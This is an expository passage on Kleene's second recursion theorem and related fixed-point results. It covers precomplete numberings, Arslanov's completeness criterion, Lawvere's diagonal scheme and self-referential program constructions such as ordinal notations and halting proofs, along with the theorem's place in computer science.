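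The numbering of programs has this property. Given ψ, let t(n) be the code of a program that computes ψ(n) and then runs the program with that code on its input. One can write this program down even if ψ(n) has no value.

Ershov proved that for every precomplete numbering and every total computable h there is an e with h(e) ~ e. Barendregt and Terwijn (2018), in *Fixed Point Theorems for Precomplete Numberings*, prove a version with parameters, and without the parameter their argument is only a few lines long. Precompleteness gives a total computable d such that d(x) ~ φ_x(x) whenever φ_x(x) is defined. Let b be an index of the function that takes x to h(d(x)). Then

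d(b) ~ φ_b(b) = h(d(b)),

so d(b) is a fixed point.

An example from Barendregt and Terwijn shows that the theorem does not extend to every numbering. The sentences of Peano arithmetic are numbered by their codes, and two sentences count as the same if the theory proves them equivalent. Negation is a computable operation on codes, but no sentence is provably equivalent to its own negation if the theory is consistent, so this numbering is not precomplete. The diagonal lemma still holds because it concerns only operations that a formula θ(v) can express. Negation is not such an operation, since by Tarski's theorem no θ(v) makes θ(⌜σ⌝) provably equivalent to the negation of σ for every σ.

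Precompleteness is sufficient for fixed points but not necessary. *Effectively infinite classes of numberings and fixed point theorems* (Faizrahmanov, 2023) gives conditions under which a family has many numberings that satisfy the recursion theorem without being precomplete. The family of all computably enumerable sets meets these conditions. Barendregt and Terwijn asked whether a numbering must be precomplete if it satisfies the recursion theorem with parameters, in which a program computes the fixed points. Terwijn's 2024 survey lists this as open.

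### Arslanov's completeness criterion

A function h is *fixed-point-free* if φ_h(e) ≠ φ_e for every e. Rogers's theorem says that no computable function is fixed-point-free, but some noncomputable functions are. For example, if program e halts on input 0, let h(e) be the code of a program that never halts. Otherwise, let h(e) be the code of a program that always returns 0. Programs e and h(e) then always behave differently on input 0. Computing h requires deciding which programs halt on input 0.

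Arslanov's completeness criterion states that a computably enumerable set A computes a fixed-point-free function if and only if A computes the halting set K. A set is *computably enumerable* if a program can list its members. A computes a function or set if a program that can look up which numbers belong to A can compute it. K contains every e such that φ_e(e) is defined. The criterion goes back to Arslanov, Nadyrov and Solov'ev's *A criterion for the completeness of recursively enumerable sets* (1977).

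Barendregt and Terwijn prove the harder direction as follows. Suppose that h is computable from A.

1. Since a program can list A, it can make a sequence of guesses at each h(n), using at stage s the members of A found so far. The guesses are eventually right, and A can compute a stage m(n) from which they stay right.
2. The theorem with parameters gives a total computable function r with the following property. If n appears in a listing of K at stage s, then program r(n) behaves like the program whose code is the stage-s guess at h(r(n)).
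3. If that guess is right for some n in K, then r(n) is a fixed point of h.
4. If the guess is wrong for every n in K, then every n in K appears in the listing before stage m(r(n)). One could then decide whether n is in K by computing m(r(n)) from A and checking the listing up to that stage. So A computes K.

If A does not compute K, some r(n) with n in K must therefore be a fixed point. The proof gives an infinite list of candidates, but no way to tell which is a fixed point. Terwijn's *The Noneffectivity of Arslanov's Completeness Criterion and Related Theorems* shows that this is unavoidable, because the analogue of the recursion theorem with parameters is false. The condition that A be computably enumerable is necessary, because some sets that are not computably enumerable compute a fixed-point-free function without computing K.

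The criterion holds for every precomplete numbering, a result Terwijn's survey credits to Victor Selivanov. Albert Visser extended Ershov's theorem in another direction. Let δ be a partial computable function such that δ(n) ~ n never holds. Visser proved that, for a precomplete numbering, one can choose the function t in the definition so that δ(t(n)) is undefined whenever ψ(n) is. It follows that δ cannot be total, which gives Ershov's theorem.

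Terwijn combined this result with Arslanov's for the standard numbering of computably enumerable sets, allowing δ to be computable from any computably enumerable set A that does not compute K. In 2024 it was still unknown whether the combined theorem holds for every precomplete numbering, and whether a suitable form of Arslanov's criterion holds for all partial combinatory algebras, which are abstract structures whose elements can act as programs on one another.

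### Lawvere's diagonal scheme

William Lawvere gave a general form of the diagonal argument in 1969, using category theory, which studies objects through the permitted maps between them. Higuchi first explains it with an ordinary table. Suppose that E(a,x) is the entry in row a and column x, that all entries belong to a set B, and that every function from column numbers to B appears as a row. Then every function g from B to B has a fixed point. The function that takes x to g(E(x,x)) must be some row a, and in column a this gives

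E(a,a) = g(E(a,a)).

For ordinary sets, such a table exists only if B has a single element, because otherwise some g moves every element. In a category, the table need only contain the permitted maps, so B can be larger.

Let E(a,x) be the function with index φ_a(x), or the function with no values if φ_a(x) is undefined. The universal function and the s-m-n theorem give a total computable q such that φ_{q(x)} = E(x,x) for every x. Given a total computable h, let b be an index of the function that takes x to h(q(x)). Then E(b,x) = φ_{h(q(x))} for every x. Taking x = b gives φ_{q(b)} = E(b,b) = φ_{h(q(b))}, so q(b) is a fixed point of h in the sense of Rogers's theorem.

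This calculation has the same pattern as Lawvere's, but his g acts on the entries of the table, which here are functions. Only an extensional h gives such a g. For example, h(n) = n + 1 may send two codes of the same function to codes of different functions. Kavvos therefore compares Lawvere's theorem to a restricted version of the first recursion theorem, and proves a more general theorem that corresponds to Kleene's theorem of 1938. Ikeda's *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* (2026) builds codes into the categorical framework. Its fixed-point theorem generalises the diagonal lemma and unifies several of the results that Kavvos studied.

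Terwijn notes that Arslanov's criterion does not follow Lawvere's scheme. If h is computable only from A, the function that takes x to h(q(x)) may have no index, so the table may lack the row that the diagonal argument needs.

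## Programs that obtain and use their own code

Most applications of Kleene's 1938 theorem describe a program step by step in ordinary language, with "obtain your own code" as one of the steps, and don't mention s(p,p) or fixed points. Moschovakis reports that the logician Leo Harrington often begins a complicated construction by invoking the theorem with "You got it!", meaning that if you need the code of the program you are defining, you can use it.

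To justify the instruction, we write the program with a variable e wherever its own code should appear, and treat e as a second input alongside x. The resulting program has no self-reference and computes a partial computable function f(e,x). We write it assuming that e is the code of the finished program. This assumption may fail for some values of e, but Kleene's theorem gives an e such that φ_e(x) ≃ f(e,x) for every x, and for that e the assumption holds.

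A simple example is a program that returns 1 if its input is its own code and 0 otherwise. Here f(e,x) is 1 if x = e and 0 otherwise, which is clearly computable. Fenner (2024) gives this example in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* and cautions that a Turing machine has to construct its own description before using it, although it is convenient to imagine that the description is on the tape from the start.

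### Translating notations for ordinals

Kleene first applied the theorem to ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and after all of these comes ω + ω. Every ordinal is 0, the successor of another ordinal, or a limit, meaning a nonzero ordinal like ω that has no immediate predecessor.

Programs work on numbers, so Kleene used numbers as names for ordinals. A *notation system* in his sense is a set of such names together with three programs:

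- One program determines whether a name x stands for 0, a successor or a limit.
- One takes a name x of a successor to a name P(x) of its predecessor.
- One takes a name x of a limit to names Q(x,0), Q(x,1), Q(x,2), … of an increasing sequence of ordinals with that limit.

Different systems might name different ordinals. Kleene constructed a single system that names every ordinal that any of them names. In this standard system,

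- 1 names 0;
- if x names α, then 2^x names α + 1, so that 2, 4 and 16 name 1, 2 and 3;
- if program e, on the inputs 1, 2, 4, 16, …, returns names of an increasing sequence of ordinals, then 3 × 5^e names the limit of that sequence.

For example, if e is an index of the identity function, 3 × 5^e names ω.

To show that no other system goes further, Kleene translated an arbitrary notation system into the standard one. The translating program obtains its own code e and treats a name x by cases:

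1. If x names 0, return 1.
2. If x names a successor, run program e on P(x) to get y, and return 2^y.
3. If x names a limit, return 3 × 5^r, where r is the code of a program that takes the standard name of t to φ_e(Q(x,t)).

For successors, the program calls itself through its own index, as the factorial program did. For limits, it returns the code r of another program that translates names on request, because it could not translate infinitely many names before returning. It needs the number e to write r, and the s-m-n theorem gives a way to compute r from e and x. Kleene later remarked that this kind of dependence on the code itself was useful in the applications.

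Induction on ordinals shows the translation is correct. Suppose it works for all names of ordinals below α, and let x name α. If α is a successor, y is a standard name of its predecessor, so 2^y names α. If α is a limit, program r returns standard names of an increasing sequence with limit α, so 3 × 5^r names α.

This way of turning a recursion on ordinals into a program is now called *effective grounded recursion*. Moschovakis also considers a system that uses 7^e in place of 3 × 5^e and runs e on t itself, not on the standard name of t. It seems obvious that this system names the same ordinals, but the proof needs translations in both directions, and he knows no way to prove it except by effective grounded recursion.

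### Self-reproducing machines

Moschovakis writes that, as far as he knows, Kleene applied the theorem only in this way. A possible exception is Kleene's work in 1951 on von Neumann's self-reproducing automata. Kleene says in his memoir that he used the theorem in that work, but gives no details. He spent that summer at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, where he read von Neumann's Hixon Symposium lecture on the theory of automata.

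The self-reproducing Turing machine that Moschovakis derives from the theorem requires a way to write machines down. Each instruction consists of the current state, the symbol under the head, the new state, the symbol to print and a move. Moschovakis writes the states in binary and the three moves as 10, 00 and 01, and separates the parts with commas. Every machine that works on an alphabet containing 0, 1 and the comma can therefore be described in that alphabet, and the derivation works for every such alphabet. The resulting machine prints its own description but does not construct a second machine.

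### Constructions that use their own index

In 1955, Myhill published what Moschovakis believes to be the first important application of the recursion theorem by someone other than Kleene, with the possible exception of work by Clifford Spector in the same year. A computably enumerable set A is *creative* if there is a partial computable function u such that, whenever program e halts on no member of A, u(e) is defined and is a number outside A on which program e does not halt. Any attempt to list the numbers outside A therefore misses one, and u computes it. Myhill proved that every creative set A is complete, meaning that every computably enumerable set B has a computable translation into A.

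Given a number x, consider the program that, on input t,

1. obtains its own code z;
2. lists B until x appears;
3. computes u(z), and halts if t = u(z) but runs forever if not.

The version of Kleene's theorem with parameters gives a total computable function that takes each x to z. If x is not in B, program z never halts, so u(z) has a value and lies outside A. Now suppose x is in B. Program z can then halt only on u(z). If u(z) had no value, z would never halt, which would imply that u(z) has a value, a contradiction. So u(z) has a value, and z halts on it. If u(z) were outside A, program z would halt on no member of A, so by the choice of u it would not halt on u(z). But it does, so u(z) is in A. The function that takes x to u(z) is therefore the required translation.

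Robert Solovay used the theorem in 1976 to determine the general laws of the phrase "it is provable in Peano arithmetic that". A crucial step in his proof defines a function using a code for the function itself. Solovay wrote: "The apparent circularity is handled, using the recursion theorem, in the usual way." Moschovakis cannot see how anyone could have constructed this function, or even thought of it, without the theorem.

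Constructions of this kind are also natural in computable structure theory, which studies programs that describe mathematical structures. Lakerdas-Gayle (2026), in *Weakly uniform computable categoricity and function composition*, discusses chains such as 0 → 1 → 2 → …, possibly with the numbers in another order. Program e describes a chain if it determines, for all a and b, whether b comes immediately after a. For each chain described this way, some program computes the position of every number by counting from the first element. But no program g can convert every such e into the code g(e) of a program that computes positions in the chain e describes. Lakerdas-Gayle shows that finding these programs from e is exactly as hard as solving the halting problem.

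Kleene's theorem gives a direct proof that g does not exist. Suppose that it did. The following program describes a chain while it builds it:

1. Obtain your own code e.
2. Start the chain with 0, and keep adding unused numbers at the end.
3. Meanwhile, compute g(e) and run the resulting program on 0.
4. If it returns 0, put one unused number in front of 0, and then continue adding numbers at the end.

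In either case, the result is a chain with e as an index. If program g(e) returns 0, then 0 is in position 1. Otherwise, 0 stays in position 0. So program g(e) fails to give the position of 0. The construction can apply g to e because it has e before the chain is finished.

### Halting and shortest programs

The undecidability of the halting problem has an especially short proof in this style. Suppose that a total computable function D is meant to solve the problem, with D(e,x) = 1 if program e halts on x and D(e,x) = 0 if it does not. Consider the program that, on input x,

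1. obtains its own code e;
2. computes D(e,x);
3. runs forever if the answer is 1, and returns 0 if it is not.

The program halts on x if D(e,x) = 0 and does not halt on x if D(e,x) = 1, so D is wrong about this program at every input x. Fenner gives this proof for the closely related question of whether a machine accepts its input.

Another of Fenner's proofs uses a program's length. Call a program *shortest* if no shorter program computes the same function. Every partial computable function has at least one shortest program, so there are infinitely many of them. Suppose that a program E could list infinitely many shortest programs and nothing else. Consider the program that, on input x,

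1. obtains its own code and measures its length n;
2. runs E until it produces a program m longer than n;
3. runs m on x and returns the result.

The second step always ends, because only finitely many programs have length n or less. The new program therefore computes the same function as m. But it has length n and m is longer, so m is not a shortest program. This contradiction shows that E does not exist.

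It follows that no program can turn every program into a shortest one for the same function. If one could, running it on all programs in turn would list infinitely many shortest programs. The task remains impossible even if the results may be as long as the square of the shortest possible length. The proof is the same, except that the second step waits for a program longer than n².

In the halting proof, the program uses its code only as an input to D. The proof about shortest programs also uses the length of the code, which can differ between programs that compute the same function.

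### What a program cannot do with its code

A program cannot decide how it will behave just by having its own code. It can pass the code to an interpreter, but a program defined to return its own output plus 1 is still undefined at every input.

Fenner describes a program that obtains its own code and searches the proofs of a theory such as Peano arithmetic for a proof that the program never halts. If it finds one, it halts. If the theory proves only true sentences, no such proof exists, so the program searches forever. The sentence stating that the program never halts is then true but unprovable in the theory.

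These results rule out a general method, but particular programs can still return correct information about themselves. For example, if the output 1 stands for "this program halts on every input" and a program always returns 1, its output is correct.

Another limit is that Kleene's theorem shows how to build a new program with access to its own code, but does not give that access to an existing program. Let q be any program, and let f(e,x) ≃ φ_q(x). The theorem yields a program e that computes the same function as q and constructs its own code, e, rather than q, along the way. This leaves program q unchanged.

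Program e reconstructs its text from a quotation that the construction put in it, and does not inspect itself while it runs. If one adds a space to the end of the text e in the earlier Python example, the result is a different program that still returns the text without the space. In general, editing such a program can leave it with an outdated copy of its code. The theorem therefore does not show that a given computer or other device can read its own memory or program.

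Fenner remarks that the theorem refutes a naive objection to artificial intelligence, that machines cannot act like humans because humans are self-aware and machines are not. The refutation holds only if self-awareness means having a description of oneself, since the theorem provides nothing more.

### Self-reference in computer science

Abramsky (2017), in *Intensionality, Definability and Computation*, calls Kleene's second recursion theorem "strangely absent from Computer Science". The standard account of recursion in programming languages uses least fixed points, as in the first recursion theorem. Under that account, a program that receives another program as an argument can only call it and use the results. With access to the code, it could also count the symbols, analyse the text or change it. Interpreters and program analysers use code in this way, but programmers usually keep the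 program doing the manipulating separate from the program being manipulated, and regard mixing the two as bad practice.

Abramsky suggests that computer scientists have avoided such methods because reliable software is hard enough to write without them, but he thinks the field must eventually adopt them. He adds that one can view Kleene's theorem as strictly stronger than the theorem about least fixed points. This view needs some care, because the 1938 construction is guaranteed to produce the least fixed point only if one first rewrites the program as Rogers did.

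Jones has tried to use the theorem, along with other basic results of computability theory, as a programming tool. He treats the s-m-n theorem as a method for specialising programs, and Kleene's theorem as *reflection*, a program's access to its own text. Specialisation has been a practical success. An interpreter takes a source program and its data as inputs, and fixing the source program gives a compiled version of it. Applying the specialiser to itself, with the interpreter as the fixed input, gives a compiler. A group in Copenhagen, where Jones worked, first did this in full on a computer in 1985.

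It is less clear whether Kleene's theorem will be as useful. In *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion*, Kavvos (2016) cites Abramsky's complaint alongside Jones's own doubts on this point. Kavvos sympathises with Abramsky, but says it remains unclear what the extra power is good for, apart from diagonal arguments and various kinds of reflection.

Jones's experiments suggest one reason for the neglect. To compute n!, the program from Kleene's theorem runs an interpreter on its own code with input n − 1. The interpreted program then does the same with n − 2, so a second interpreter runs inside the first, and so on for n levels. Each interpreter slows down everything inside it, so the running time grows exponentially with n. Jones can obtain the code in a fixed number of steps, so the slowdown comes from running it.

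In 1989, Jones and his colleagues avoided the nested interpreters by changing the language. They added a constant whose value is the text of the running program, and an instruction that lets a program use the interpreter already running it. Computing a factorial then took linear time. Jones calls this solution somewhat inelegant, and it slows every program down because all of them must run on an interpreter. In 2013, he still listed whether one could avoid both problems as an open question. Guillaume Bonfante removed a smaller inefficiency by adding a step to the specialiser that deletes unused code, so a program that never uses its own text no longer constructs it.

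The theorem has a few uses in computer science, such as the transpilers for mutual attestation mentioned earlier. Computer viruses are another natural subject because they copy their own code. Jones mentions a group in Nancy, led by Jean-Yves Marion, that has related viruses to Kleene's theorem.

Many programming languages also offer built-in reflection, without using the theorem. In the thesis on intensional recursion, a topic Abramsky suggested, Kavvos says that these features lead to serious bugs, which supports Abramsky's explanation. Kavvos responds with a small typed language that separates a program's code from its value. One of the language's rules provides the kind of recursion in Kleene's theorem, and Kavvos proves that the language remains consistent when this rule is combined with operations on code.
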